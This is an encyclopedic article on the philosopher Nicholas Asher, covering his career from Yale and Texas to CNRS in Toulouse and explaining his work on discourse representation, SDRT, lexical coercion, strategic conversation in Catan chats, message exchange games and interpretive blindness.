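# Nicholas Asher: career, theory of meaning and work on the limits of language models

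## How did a philosopher at Texas come to work in a computer science institute in Toulouse?

Nicholas Asher is an American philosopher and formal semanticist. He taught at the University of Texas at Austin from 1982 to 2006, then became a research director at CNRS, the French national centre for scientific research. His laboratory there is IRIT, the institute for computer science research in Toulouse. Linguists know him mainly for SDRT, a theory of how sentences combine into coherent discourse, which he developed largely with Alex Lascarides. A short profile in *C3-PO*, by VanRullen, Asher and colleagues, lists him as emeritus, but he has continued to publish. *Minimal Clips, Maximum Salience*, by Pennec, Liu, Asher and colleagues (2026), is about summarising long videos automatically.

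People interested in AI read Asher chiefly for his argument that language models cannot fully learn the meanings of words as ordinary as "every" and "not". A language model learns from text to assign probabilities to words or strings in a context. The argument comes from formal semantics and is hard to follow without a few of that field's basic ideas. Asher was also the first scientific director of ANITI, one of the four AI institutes that France set up in 2019.

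### Some ideas from formal semantics

Formal semantics uses logic and mathematics to study linguistic meaning. For example, the sentence "Anna is asleep and Ben is cooking" is true if both halves are true and false otherwise, and the same rule works for almost any two sentences joined by "and". Semanticists look for such rules across a whole language, so that the meaning of a sentence follows from the meanings of its words and how they fit together.

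The truth conditions of a sentence are the circumstances in which it would be true. "There is milk in the fridge" is true in every circumstance in which the fridge holds some milk. Someone in another city can know this without knowing whether there is any milk, so knowing what a sentence means is different from knowing whether it is true. A common way to express this mathematically is to treat the meaning of a sentence as the set of all circumstances in which it is true.

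One sentence entails another when the second is true in every circumstance in which the first is true. The circumstances in which the first is true are then a subset of those in which the second is true. "Maria bought a red bicycle" entails "Maria bought a bicycle", but not the other way round, since she might have bought a green one. Entailment is stricter than suggestion: "Some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there but doesn't entail it, because the sentence is still true if everybody has gone home.

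Universal quantification is a statement about every member of a domain, as in "Every window in the house is shut". Logicians write this as ∀x (Wx → Sx), which means that for any x, if x is a window in the house, then x is shut. A single open window makes the sentence false, however many others are shut. The word "every" also determines what follows from a sentence. "Every student passed" entails "Every first-year student passed", but "Some student passed" does not entail "Some first-year student passed". If somebody accepted that every student had passed and that first-years are students, but denied that every first-year had passed, we would start to wonder whether they understood the word "every".

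That suspicion is close to the centre of Asher's philosophy. He holds that semantic competence, the ability to grasp what expressions mean, includes drawing the inferences they license.

### A dissertation about understanding

Asher first studied the humanities. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists two Yale degrees from 1976, a master's in philosophy and a bachelor's in philosophy and in history, the arts and letters. That year he won a Yale prize for an undergraduate essay on the fifteenth-century theologian Nicholas of Cusa and on what makes an individual thing the thing it is. He then went to Oxford on a fellowship and completed a second bachelor's degree, in mathematics and philosophy, in 1978. He returned to Yale and finished his doctorate in 1982 under Ruth Barcan Marcus, one of the founders of quantified modal logic, which combines "every" and "some" with "necessarily" and "possibly".

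Asher's dissertation was called "Truth Conditions and Semantic Competence: Toward a Theory of Linguistic Understanding". The title links the truth conditions of sentences to speakers' linguistic competence, which Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, describe as "the ability of speakers to understand their language". The simplest account of how the two are related is that understanding a sentence is knowing its truth conditions.

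This answer has problems. Anyone can see that "The frobnitz is blue" is true exactly when the frobnitz is blue, even without knowing what a frobnitz is. So a person may be able to state a sentence's truth condition correctly and still not understand the sentence. The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett had raised a different worry, about sentences whose truth nobody can check, such as a claim about every whole number. If no speaker can check every case, it is unclear what knowing the truth condition consists in, or how a speaker's behavior could show that knowledge. Asher followed this dispute, and in 1991 he reviewed Crispin Wright's book on it, *Realism, Meaning and Truth*, for the *Philosophical Review*.

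Asher returned to the dissertation's question in "Semantic Competence, Linguistic Understanding and a Theory of Concepts", a 36-page article published in *Philosophical Studies* in 1988. The first two terms of the title come from the dissertation. The third is new, and the frobnitz example suggests why it belongs there. The speaker in that example lacks the concept of a frobnitz, so an account of understanding has to include some explanation of what it is to have a concept. Having the concept of a frobnitz presumably means being able to tell frobnitzes from other things and knowing what follows from something's being a frobnitz.

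He had already put the same question to an AI audience in 1984, two years after his doctorate, in a paper called "Linguistic Understanding and Non-Monotonic Reasoning", which he gave at a workshop of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in New Paltz, New York. Everyday reasoning is non-monotonic, which means that extra premises can cancel a conclusion, as they never can in standard logic. If we hear that Sam has a dog, we assume that it can bark, but we drop the assumption when we learn that the dog has had throat surgery. Much of what a listener takes from ordinary talk seems to rest on such assumptions, and AI researchers wanted a logic for them because they hoped to build machines that could reason the same way.

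### Texas, 1982 to 2006

Asher joined the philosophy department at Austin as an assistant professor in 1982. He became associate professor in 1987 and full professor in 1992, added a professorship in linguistics in 1997, and chaired the philosophy department from 2001 to 2005. The profile in *C3-PO* lists him only as "Professor" from 1982 to 2006. He taught graduate seminars on the philosophy of language and formal semantics, as well as set theory, model theory and non-monotonic reasoning.

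Asher's early papers mostly concern cases that the picture of meaning as a set of circumstances can't handle, and belief reports are the best-known case. "Seven times eight is fifty-six" and "Twenty-nine is a prime number" are both true in all circumstances. On the simple picture they have the same meaning, so anyone who believes one should believe the other, but many schoolchildren believe only the first. Asher (1986), in *Belief in discourse representation theory*, approached the problem through DRT, the theory of how meaning builds up across sentences that the Dutch philosopher Hans Kamp had published in 1981. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) explains that DRT broke with the classical formal semantics of the 1970s by interpreting whole discourses as well as single sentences, and by being "mentalist and representationalist". A hearer builds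 up a representation as the sentences come in, and the representation has truth conditions. This helps with belief because two representations can differ even when their truth conditions are the same. In the 1986 paper's acknowledgements, Asher thanks "especially Hans Kamp", along with a Texas colleague, Daniel Bonevac.

He worked with Bonevac on reports of perception. Their earliest joint work in the bibliography of Philosophie.ch's *Nicholas Asher* is "How Extensional Is Extensional Perception?", from 1985. If Bob is the mayor, "Alice saw Bob smile" seems to entail that Alice saw the mayor smile, whether or not she knew he was the mayor, but "Alice saw that Bob was smiling" does not entail that she saw that the mayor was smiling. Philosophers call a context extensional if one description of a thing can be swapped for another in this way, and the question in the title is how far reports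 of the first kind allow such swaps.

Asher's work with Kamp addressed a harder problem, the paradox of the Knower. Grim's *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower* traces it to David Kaplan and Richard Montague, who derived it from the older puzzle of the surprise examination. A simple version uses a sentence D that amounts to "Nobody knows D".

1. Suppose that somebody knows D. Whatever is known is true, so D is true.
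2. But D states that nobody knows it, which contradicts the supposition. So nobody knows D.
3. That is exactly what D states, so D is true.
4. We have now proved D, and we know what we have proved. So somebody knows D, which contradicts step 2.

Each step uses only a modest principle about knowledge. The argument also needs a sentence that refers to itself, and arithmetic supplies one if "knows" is a predicate, an expression that attaches to the name of a sentence as "is long" does. Grim (1993), in *Operators in the paradox of the knower*, reports the usual lesson, which is that necessity and similar notions must instead be operators, which attach directly to a sentence as "not" does. This lesson is awkward for anyone who explains belief as a relation to a representation, because representations can be named. So the paradox threatened the approach that DRT made attractive. Asher and Kamp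 (1986), in *The knower's paradox and representational theories of attitudes*, took up the conflict at a conference on reasoning about knowledge in Monterey, California. A 75-page chapter followed in 1989, with "Type-Free Logic and Semantics for the Attitudes" in its title. A type-free logic allows self-reference in the language, so it must avoid paradox by some means other than sorting sentences into levels and forbidding any sentence to refer to its own level.

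Asher also worked with computers. In 1986, at a conference in Bonn, he and Hajime Wada presented a program that implemented DRT together with a theory of grammar. It was written in Prolog, a logic-based programming language. In 1986-87 he co-led a research project, "The Representation of Attitudes for Computer Natural Language Understanding", supported by the information science division of the US National Science Foundation. He spoke on the computational side of DRT at IBM in Heidelberg in 1987 and at IBM in Los Angeles in 1988. The earliest doctoral thesis he lists as having supervised at Texas, by Munindar Singh in 1992, was in computer science.

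### The way to Toulouse

Asher's European career began in Germany, with a summer at Tübingen in 1987. From 1989 to 1991 he was a visiting associate professor at the University of Stuttgart, in its institute for natural language processing, and he returned there for the summer of 1992. Kamp taught at both Texas and Stuttgart. The *C3-PO* profile dates the first Stuttgart visit to 1989-90 only, but Asher also lists a German research grant at the same institute for 1989 to 1991, which fits the longer dates. His first papers with Lascarides appeared in 1991. That year he and Michael Morreau also presented "Commonsense Entailment", a logic of default reasoning, at the main international AI conference.

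His connection with Toulouse goes back at least to 1989, the year his long stay in Stuttgart began. He was an outside examiner that year for Myriam Bras's thesis at Université Paul Sabatier, the science university where IRIT has its offices, and in 1991 for Laure Vieu's. He also lectured at the university in October 1990. Bras and Vieu soon became his co-authors. He wrote with Bras on how French texts convey the order of events, and with Vieu on a logic of parts, wholes and contact meant to capture the geometry of common sense.

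Asher then took his first research post at IRIT, as an associate research director for CNRS in cognitive science from September 1992 to September 1993. He held the same rank from January to July 1994, in CNRS's computer science section. He returned to Toulouse in the summer of 1997 as a visiting professor of computer science at Paul Sabatier, and in the summer of 2000 as an associate research director with a syntax and semantics team at Le Mirail, another university in the city. Between those visits he taught for a summer in Paris. CNRS gave him a permanent post at IRIT in 2006, fourteen years after his first appointment there.

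Neither the *Curriculum Vitae* nor the biographical note in Asher's *Theorie et Praxis*, the abstract of a 2011 talk, explains why he took the post at CNRS. The first lists only dates and titles, and the second goes straight from his 24 years at Texas to the new post. Asher had been raising questions about understanding at AI conferences since 1984, and the computer scientists in Toulouse had given him three temporary posts before he joined them permanently, so the move was not a mid-career change of field.

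Asher's departure from Texas was also gradual. He was principal investigator on an American grant for research on discourse structure that ran from January 2006 to December 2008. Seven of the seventeen Texas theses on his list date from after the move, the last two from 2012. The description of his field changed more visibly. CNRS Images (2019) calls him a researcher in computer science in the caption to a portrait for the silver medal CNRS awarded him that year. The Toulouse Mind & Brain Institute's *Nicholas Asher* is a little closer to his 1982 dissertation, listing interests that range from formal models of meaning to the "philosophical foundations of computation".

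## What do his books and his work with Alex Lascarides say about meaning?

Asher's three main books are about how much of what we understand comes from context. *Reference to Abstract Objects in Discourse* (1993) and *Logics of Conversation* (2003) deal with what earlier sentences contribute to the meaning of a new one. *Lexical Meaning in Context* (2011) deals with what words contribute to each other's meaning. He started from Kamp's theory, DRT.

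### Pronouns in DRT

When we read "A farmer chased a donkey. He caught it," we take "he" to be the farmer, but "a farmer" doesn't name anybody. A logician would translate the first sentence as "there are an x and a y such that x is a farmer, y is a donkey and x chased y". The variables x and y mean nothing outside that formula, so "he" in the second sentence has nothing to refer back to.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, DRT solves this by dividing the hearer's representation into a list of discourse referents, which stand for the things under discussion, and a list of conditions on them. "A farmer chased a donkey" adds the referents x and y, with the conditions that x is a farmer, y is a donkey and x chased y. "He caught it" adds v and w, which need antecedents, and the condition that v caught w. The hearer sets v = x and w = y. The whole representation is then true if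 some farmer chased and caught some donkey.

A representation can also contain smaller ones. "Pedro doesn't own a donkey" puts the donkey's referent in a smaller representation under a negation sign, where later pronouns can't be linked to it. That is why "Pedro doesn't own a donkey. It is grey" sounds wrong. Lascarides and Asher give a similar example with "every" in *Segmented Discourse Representation Theory*. "A man walked in. He ordered a beer" is fine, but "Every man walked in. He ordered a beer" is not.

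These predictions are DRT's main success, but they depend entirely on words like "not", "if" and "every". In a text without such words, DRT lets a pronoun pick up any earlier referent of the right gender and number. Kamp's theory also had no referents for propositions, the things people believe or deny.

### Facts, events and propositions

Asher's 1993 book is about reference to the events, propositions and facts that whole sentences describe. Pronouns often refer to such things. After "Tom resigned", we can continue with "It happened on Friday", where "it" refers to an event, "Nobody believed it", where "it" refers to a proposition, or "That is why the shares fell", where "that" refers to a fact. Events differ from propositions in having a time and a place, and propositions differ from facts in that they can be false. The book's subtitle is "A Philosophical Semantics for Natural Language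 Metaphysics", and the metaphysics in question is the one that our ordinary ways of talking seem to assume.

Lascarides and Asher use a story about a trial to show that the simplest repair to DRT, adding referents for propositions, isn't enough. One plaintiff missed promotion three times, another went five years without a raise, and a third earned less than men in the same job. The story ends "But the jury didn't believe this." "This" can mean the last claim or all three together, but not the middle claim alone. DRT doesn't rule out that reading, because the story has no "not" or "every" in the relevant place.

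The organisation of the text seems to rule it out. The three claims form a list under an unstated topic, that three plaintiffs complained of ill-treatment. A new sentence can connect to the end of the list or to the topic. If the storyteller states the topic just before the sentence about the jury, "this" has to mean all three claims. To explain such cases, Asher added discourse relations to DRT, creating Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT).

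### Inferring a relation

Asher developed SDRT over the following decade with Alex Lascarides, who had written her 1988 Edinburgh doctorate on the meaning of the progressive ("was crossing the road") and now holds a chair in semantics there. In their book *Logics of Conversation* (2003), Asher and Lascarides start from the observation that people often mean more than they say, and argue that hearers fill much of the gap by assuming that a discourse makes sense as a whole.

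In SDRT a text consists of labelled segments, usually clauses, which can combine into larger segments. For each new segment, the interpreter has to work out which earlier segment it connects to, by which relation, and what the connection adds to the meaning. Lascarides's summary, *Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT)*, stresses that these three decisions depend on each other.

The relations have their own truth conditions. If Explanation holds between two segments, the event in the later one caused the event in the earlier one. Narration means that the events happened in the order they are told, and Elaboration means that the later segment describes the same event in more detail. All three entail that both segments are true, while Correction entails that the earlier segment is false.

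The best-known examples come from a paper of 1991. "Max stood up. John greeted him" and "Max fell. John pushed him" have the same grammar and the same tenses. But we understand that Max stood up before the greeting and fell after the push. Lascarides and Asher, in *Discourse Relations and Defeasible Knowledge*, explain the difference with default rules, which have the form A > B, "if A, then normally B". In the later overview, many of the rules for discourse follow this pattern:

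(?(α, β, λ) ∧ Info(α, β, λ)) > R(α, β, λ)

Here α is an earlier segment, β is the new one, and λ labels the larger segment they form. The question mark stands for a connection of an unknown kind. So the formula means that if β connects to α somehow, and certain information about them holds, the relation between them is normally R.

In the 1991 version, Narration needs no extra information. Any two connected clauses normally form a narrative, because speakers normally tell things in order. "Max stood up. John greeted him" therefore gets its natural reading. The other example takes more steps:

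1. The clauses connect somehow, so the Narration rule applies. It supports the conclusion that the fall came before the push.
2. The clauses describe x falling and y pushing x. A causal rule covers exactly this case, and it supports the conclusion that the push caused the fall.
3. An effect cannot come before its cause, so one of these conclusions has to go.
4. Any pair of clauses that meets the condition of the causal rule also meets the condition of the Narration rule, but not the other way round. The causal rule is more specific, so it overrides the Narration rule.
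5. A further default rule takes us from the causal link to Explanation, and overrides Narration for the same reason.

Lascarides and Asher call this pattern the Penguin Principle, after a stock example. Birds normally fly, penguins are birds, and penguins normally don't fly. If all we know about Tweety is that she is a penguin, we conclude that she doesn't fly. When two rules conflict and neither is more specific, the logic supports no conclusion. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't, we can't tell what to expect of a Quaker who is also a Republican.

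Lascarides and Asher gave a fuller account in their 1993 paper *Temporal interpretation, discourse relations and commonsense entailment*. They attribute the different readings of grammatically similar texts to knowledge of causes and of how people use language.

### The right frontier

World knowledge alone would give the wrong order of events for some texts. Suppose we read that John hit Max on the neck, Max fell, John pushed him, and Max rolled over the edge of a cliff. We understand that the push came after the fall, even though pushes usually cause falls. SDRT explains this with a constraint on where new segments can attach. A story about an evening out, adapted from the same overview, shows how the constraint works.

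1. John had a wonderful evening.
2. He had a superb dinner.
3. He ate salmon.
4. He got through a lot of cheese.
5. He won a dancing competition.
6. It was a beautiful pink.

The last sentence is baffling, although the salmon is the only pink thing mentioned. DRT would allow "it" to refer to the salmon. In SDRT, the dinner and the dancing elaborate the evening, so they sit below it in the structure. The salmon and the cheese elaborate the dinner and sit lower still. Narration links segments on the same level, so it connects the salmon to the cheese and the dinner to the dancing.

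The right frontier constraint allows a new segment to attach only to the last segment or to one above it. The segments above it are any larger segment that contains it and any segment that it elaborates or explains, and so on up to the top. After the dancing competition, the open segments are the dancing itself, the evening, and the larger segments around them, but the salmon is closed. The sentence about the color becomes clear if we move it to just after "He ate salmon". Similarly, in the cliff story, if the push explained the fall, it would also have to connect to the blow, which is another cause of the fall, but the blow is closed by then. Contrast and Parallel are exceptions to the constraint and can reach further back.

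In *Testing SDRT's Right Frontier* (2010), Afantenos and Asher tested the constraint on about 100 French newspaper and *Wikipedia* articles. Five linguistics students, three of them undergraduates, marked the relations in the texts, with two students working separately on each. They knew little or nothing about theories that use the constraint, and their manual didn't mention it. Afantenos and Asher added some relations that the students had left implicit, rebuilt each structure one segment at a time, and checked where each new segment attached.

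On average, 95.24% of segments had at least one attachment to the right frontier, with individual students ranging from 91.93% to 98.57%. A segment can attach in several places, and 88.91% of all attachments obeyed the constraint. Afantenos and Asher, who were defending the theory, attributed the apparent violations to mouse slips and students' misconceptions about structure.

The averages are also high partly because nearly 80% of attachments were to the last segment or to a larger one containing it. Those segments are always on the frontier, so all the violations must come from the remaining attachments, where the failure rate was several times higher than the averages suggest. Still, a long text has many closed segments and few open ones, so the students probably didn't obey the constraint by luck.

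### Other theories of coherence

The main alternative to SDRT in applied work has been Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which William Mann and Sandra Thompson developed in the 1980s. It connects neighboring stretches of text, whereas SDRT lets a segment attach to a more distant one. In the evening story, SDRT can make the dancing follow the dinner itself, rather than the whole passage about dinner, salmon and cheese. Afantenos and Asher accept that one reinterpretation of RST gives an equivalent result in a case like this, but they argue that the reinterpretation fails when the intervening text is background or commentary.

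Before Asher, Jerry Hobbs had argued that we interpret pronouns as a by-product of working out how a text is coherent. In "John can open Bill's safe. He'll have to change the combination", we take "he" to be Bill because that reading makes the sentences fit together. Lascarides and Asher accept this, but object that Hobbs's system can use any information at any time. They imagine a text which states that number theory contains unsolvable problems and then gives a conjecture as an example. Any reader can see that the example elaborates the general claim, but a system that had to check whether the two sentences could be true together might have to settle the conjecture first. SDRT avoids this by building the interpretation with a separate "glue logic", which has access to the form of sentences but not to everything that follows from them. This keeps the process computable. It also seems right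 as an account of understanding, since we can follow a claim without being able to judge whether it is true.

Andrew Kehler disagreed with Lascarides and Asher about tense. On his reading, they made the order of events purely a by-product of reasoning about discourse. His *Temporal Relations* (1994) combined the idea that a past tense can refer to a time, much as a pronoun refers to a person, with the idea that coherence relations limit the order of events.

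A more basic difficulty is deciding which relations exist. Bonnie Webber and colleagues, who built a rival grammar of discourse, observe in *Anaphora and Discourse Structure* that this has been very hard to settle by either theory or evidence. The version of SDRT in the 2010 test had fifteen relations, eight that put the new segment on a lower level and seven that didn't. A mistake in that classification would move the right frontier. The constraint may not need such a list, however, because *The Right Frontier in the QUD Framework* captures the same generalisation with the questions that speakers are trying to answer.

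*Studia Logica* described *Logics of Conversation* as exploring coherence and interpretation "in a logically precise manner". In *SDRT and Continuation Semantics*, Asher and Pogodalla later noted that the book kept syntax, sentence meaning and discourse very separate, and they worked on a version that would bring the three closer together.

### Finishing a book and weighing it

Discourse can also settle what a word means. In "John bought an apartment. But he rented it", we take John to be the landlord, because renting the apartment out makes sense after buying it and also contrasts with what we expect of a buyer. In *Lexical Meaning in Context*, Asher turned to how meanings adjust within a single sentence.

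The book relies on types, which are categories that determine which expressions can combine. Asher (2013) points out in *Types and Lexical Semantics* that the logician Richard Montague used only two basic types, one for entities and one for truth values. Asher divides entities further, into physical objects, informational objects, events, places and so on. "Tuesday weighs two pounds" is then a category mistake rather than an ordinary falsehood, because "weighs" applies to physical objects and Tuesday isn't one.

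We understand "Nina finished the book" at once, though it looks as if it should be a category mistake too, since "finish" applies to events and a book is an object. We take it to mean that Nina finished reading the book, or writing it if she is a novelist. Semanticists call this coercion. Asher treats it as an adjustment in how the verb and its object combine, so that "finish" applies to an event involving the book and the word "book" can keep its usual meaning. That fits "Nina finished the book and put it back on the shelf", where "it" refers to the book, not the reading.

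"The book weighs two pounds and is a good read" poses a different problem. The first predicate describes a physical object and the second describes its content, but they share the subject "book". If "book" were ambiguous in the way that "bank" is, the sentence should sound like a pun. Asher gives "book" a dual type, written PHYS-OBJ • INFO-OBJ, so that the first predicate can apply to its physical aspect and the second to its informational one. He contrasts this with the verb "sweep". We can sweep a kitchen or sweep dust, but "John swept the dust and the kitchen" is odd. The verb's object can be either a place or a portion of matter, but not both at once, whereas a book is both a physical object and an informational one.

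The Porto linguist Purificação Silvano wrote in a review of the book that the study of word meaning had uncovered interesting phenomena but lacked a proper formal framework, which Asher set out to supply. Silvano already knew Asher, who had been an outside examiner of her doctoral thesis in 2011.

In *A Montagovian Generative Lexicon*, Mery, Bassac and Retoré proposed a simpler alternative, a modest extension of Montague's system that they hoped would be easier to implement. Asher himself reported a more serious problem with his 2011 book, where he interprets types with category theory, a very general branch of mathematics. In *Formalization of Coercions in Lexical Semantics*, he and Luo state that this approach doesn't guarantee a consistent logic, meaning one that never proves a contradiction. They turned instead to type theories that rely on rules of proof. The observations about "finish"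 and "book" don't depend on this mathematics.

### Who writes the rules?

Both SDRT and the theory of coercion need someone to supply a great deal of knowledge about the world, such as that pushes cause falls and that people read books but eat sandwiches. The practical objection is that nobody could write enough default rules by hand to interpret ordinary newspapers, let alone keep track of how they all interact.

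Lascarides and Asher saw part of this early. In a footnote to the 1991 paper, they concede that the rule about pushing and falling "may seem very 'specific'", and suggest a more general one about force and movement. In their later overview, they use a rule that covers any verb for a change together with any verb for a force that produces that kind of change. Most of the information then comes from the dictionary entries for the verbs, and the same rule would cover shoving and toppling. But that version of the theory also requires positive evidence for Narration. For example, it needs background knowledge about falls and helping to support the idea that Max's fall leads naturally to John's helping him up, and a general rule for causes doesn't provide that knowledge.

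Asher's other reply was to have programs learn the connections from examples. The American grant that he kept after leaving Texas was for combining logical and statistical approaches, and in 2007 he published a paper with Jason Baldridge and Julie Hunter on parsing the discourse structure of unrestricted texts. The right frontier constraint can help a learning program by reducing the number of places where a new segment might attach. In a 2011 talk Asher acknowledged "impressive gains" from programs that used superficial features of texts, but complained that the field had not properly addressed the theory of interpretation. With this approach, he largely gave up on handwritten rules for finding relations in bulk, but kept the part of SDRT that explains what follows once we know the relation, such as that John's push came before Max's fall.

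## What did he build in Toulouse, and with whom?

By 2011 Asher had a theory of discourse that needed data. Such theories usually came with a view of conversation inherited from Paul Grice, who explained much of what we read into each other's words by assuming that speakers cooperate. In a talk that year, Asher called this view inadequate and looked to economics and theoretical computer science for a better one. He wanted to study speakers who don't cooperate, and the European Research Council gave him 1.93 million euros for this in 2011. The project became known as STAC, short for Strategic Conversation.

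### Sheep for clay

STAC's conversations came from The Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players collect resources such as wood and wheat and use them to build roads, settlements and cities. Players rarely have everything they need, so they have to trade with their opponents. Researchers in Edinburgh recorded games on an online version with a chat window. According to STAC's website, teams there and at Heriot-Watt University also worked on programs that could play and bargain, while the Toulouse team handled the theory and annotation.

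The recordings include every dice roll and card as well as the chat, so the researchers could check what players said against what they held. *Discourse Structure and Dialogue Acts in Multiparty Dialogue* (2016), by Asher, Hunter and colleagues, describes an exchange in which one player asks whether anyone has ore and another, who has two, answers "nope sorry".

The team first cut the chat into short units and marked each as an offer, a counteroffer, an acceptance, a refusal or something else. Four annotators without special training in linguistics then decided which units were connected and by which of SDRT's relations. Pairs who annotated the same dialogue agreed fairly well about the connections (a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less well about the relations (0.58). Experts revised the results in at least five rounds. The 2016 release covers 36 games,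 with 1,081 dialogues, 9,160 turns and 10,513 relations.

About a quarter of the relations in these conversations link a question to its answer. Only 130, just over 1%, are Narration, compared with about 10% in a similar corpus of French articles. The old default rule that connected clauses normally describe events in order would therefore be a poor guide to conversations in which people bargain over wheat.

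The structure of the chats is also hard for a computer to handle. One player offers a sheep for wheat, three others turn the offer down, and the first player answers all three with a single "kk". Many theories of discourse, including RST, represent a text as a tree, in which each unit has only one parent, so they can't link the "kk" to all three refusals. SDRT can, because it allows more general graphs.

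A crude parser that attaches every unit to the one just before it gets an F1 score of 58.4% on the corpus. (F1 combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of correct links that the parser finds.) The team's first serious parser learned from the annotations how likely each pair of units was to be linked, then chose the best tree. It performed about as well as the best parsers for ordinary text at the time. But even when the researchers gave the tree-building step the correct links instead of estimates, it missed 9% of them. A later version, which replaced the trees with graphs and used constraints from SDRT to choose among them, performed better.

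### Misleading without lying

The player with two ore lied outright. Asher and Alex Lascarides were more interested in a subtler case from an American court, which they discuss in *Strategic conversation* (2013). A lawyer asked a Mr Bronston, who was under oath, whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but it suggested that he had never had one himself, which was false. He was convicted of perjury, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

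In a Gricean theory, a listener takes Bronston's reply about the company's bank account to mean "no" by assuming that he knows what the lawyer wants to find out and is trying to help. A lawyer who already suspects him of hiding an account can't assume that, so the reply should sound as irrelevant to that lawyer as "I'm six feet tall". Yet even someone who doesn't believe the reply hears it as "no".

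Asher and Lascarides therefore distinguish two kinds of cooperation. Speakers are cooperative in Grice's sense if they take on each other's goals. They are rhetorically cooperative if they make the kind of move that a helpful speaker would make, whatever their real aims. Bronston's reply is only rhetorically cooperative, but that is enough for us to hear an answer in it. This implicature is not safe, meaning that the lawyer cannot treat it as a matter of public record, because Bronston can always insist that he only mentioned the company. Asher and Lascarides prove that, in their formal model, Grice's kind of cooperation amounts to speakers having matching preferences.

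*Indirect answers and cooperation*, a commentary on a 2008 workshop paper by Asher and Lascarides, criticized an earlier stage of the idea. It argues that linguistic cooperation is essential even when people's other interests conflict, and that Asher and Lascarides had given up Grice's principles too quickly. Rhetorical cooperativity is itself a kind of linguistic cooperation, so adopting it concedes much of this criticism.

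### An unending game before a jury

It is still puzzling that Bronston says anything useful. Game theorists often model communication with a signaling game, in which one player sends a message and the other acts on it. If whatever helps one player hurts the other, the receiver has no reason to take notice of the message. If talking takes even a little effort, the sender should then keep quiet, but real opponents talk a great deal.

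Asher, Paul and Venant (2016), in *Message Exchange Games in Strategic Contexts*, answer that opponents are often talking for the benefit of a third party, which they call the Jury. The Jury scores the conversation, and it may be a real jury, an electorate or even one of the speakers. Soumya Paul had been Asher's postdoc and Antoine Venant his doctoral student. The paper came out in the *Journal of Philosophical Logic* in 2017.

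In a message exchange game, two players take turns adding finite strings of discourse moves, and because the game never ends, they produce an infinite string. A player's goal is the set of infinite strings that count as a win for that player. Each move is labelled with its speaker, because an admission from Bronston helps the lawyer more than the same words from the lawyer. The Borel hierarchy, which ranks sets of infinite strings by complexity, then provides a way to compare conversational goals.

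Asher, Paul and Venant argue that people in conflict have to act as if their conversation might go on forever, although no conversation does. If both speakers knew which turn would be the last, whoever had that turn could refuse to cooperate without facing consequences later. The other speaker, foreseeing this, would stop cooperating one turn earlier, and so on back to the beginning, so nobody would say anything. This reasoning only works if both speakers know which turn is last.

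An open-ended conversation also gives an opponent time to attack. To win, player 0 must have an answer to every attack by player 1:

attack(n, m) → ∃k (move(0, k) ∧ attack(m, k))

This means that if player 1's move m attacks player 0's move n, player 0 must make some move k that attacks m. Repeating an earlier move is not enough. In 2008 reporters asked a spokesman for Senator Norm Coleman whether a friend had bought the senator some suits. "The Senator has reported every gift he has ever received," he said, and he repeated this seven more times in two minutes. It might pass for an answer the first time, but by the end listeners will suspect that the true answer is embarrassing.

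The Jury is central to this theory, but it can be hard to tell what it has decided. Another of the paper's examples is the 1988 vice-presidential debate, in which Dan Quayle compared his experience to John Kennedy's and Lloyd Bentsen told him that he was "no Jack Kennedy". Quayle had no effective reply, and Asher and colleagues conclude that he lost. But they identify the Jury as the American electorate, which elected him vice president the following month. The model mostly assumes an unbiased, rational Jury, and voters consider more than who won an exchange. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025), a study of courtroom dialogue, borrows from the framework but departs from it, partly for practical reasons, though it describes reproducing the Jury's scoring on its data as valuable.

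### Julie Hunter and situated conversation

Julie Hunter began writing papers with Asher in 2005. She was a postdoctoral researcher with him from 2014 to 2016, during STAC, and later worked at LINAGORA, a French software company that has shared several research grants with him.

The Catan chats gave them a problem that hardly ever arises in written texts. In one game, a player uses a card to steal a resource from another, then apologises, saying they needed clay. The victim plays the same card and steals something back. The first thief writes "Touché." Nobody has mentioned the second theft, so a reader can't tell from the chat alone what the word responds to. In another game, a player who has just stolen a resource writes "you can have it back for some ore", where "it" is the stolen resource, which nobody has mentioned in the chat.

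In "A Formal Semantics for Situated Conversation" (2018), Hunter, Asher and Lascarides extended SDRT to such cases. Philosophers had long accepted that a pronoun or a word like "that" can refer to something in view. The paper's new claim was that an event can take the place of a whole clause, so that a discourse relation can connect it to what people say. To understand "touché", we have to connect it to the second theft and see that theft as a response to the first. A log entry recording that a card was played doesn't include the connection between the thefts, so the theory has to allow for both the event and how the players understand it.

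### Interpretive blindness

Asher and Hunter also worked on how beliefs affect interpretation. For example, a statement about gifts by Senator Coleman's spokesman sounds like an answer if we think the senator is honest and like an evasion if we don't. Either way, the refusal to say more seems to confirm what we thought. *Bias in Semantic and Discourse Interpretation* (2018), which they wrote with Paul, connects such biases with message exchange games.

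In *Interpretive Blindness*, Asher and Hunter (2021) apply the idea to people who learn about the world from a few favorite sources. Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.6 to a news site being reliable and 0.4 to it being unreliable. The site's reports have a probability of 0.8 if it is reliable and 0.2 if it isn't.

1. The reader's initial confidence in the reports is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.
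2. The next report arrives, and Bayes's rule raises the probability that the site is reliable to (0.8 × 0.6) / 0.56, or about 0.86.
3. Because the reader now trusts the site more, its reports become more believable too.
4. Further reports raise the probability that the site is reliable to 0.96 and then 0.99, while confidence in the reports approaches 0.8.

The reader has checked nothing against the world. Asher and Hunter then add two assumptions, that the reader expects the site to become ever more accurate and doubts whatever it leaves out. The reader's confidence in the site's reports now approaches 1, and their confidence in anything it doesn't support approaches 0. The result is interpretive blindness, which means the reader can't learn a truth if all the evidence for it comes from elsewhere.

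Judging sources by higher standards, such as whether their predictions come true, may not help, because a partisan source can attack the standards too. Asher and Hunter call testimony argumentatively complete if it has a reply to every objection, including objections to its replies, and they prove that a reader who relies on such testimony stays blind even with higher standards. They also describe a message exchange game in which an investigator keeps offering reasons to trust another source and the reader keeps finding reasons to refuse, and the investigator has no winning strategy. Even the reader's blindness is hard to confirm, because the next argument might work no matter how many the reader has rejected.

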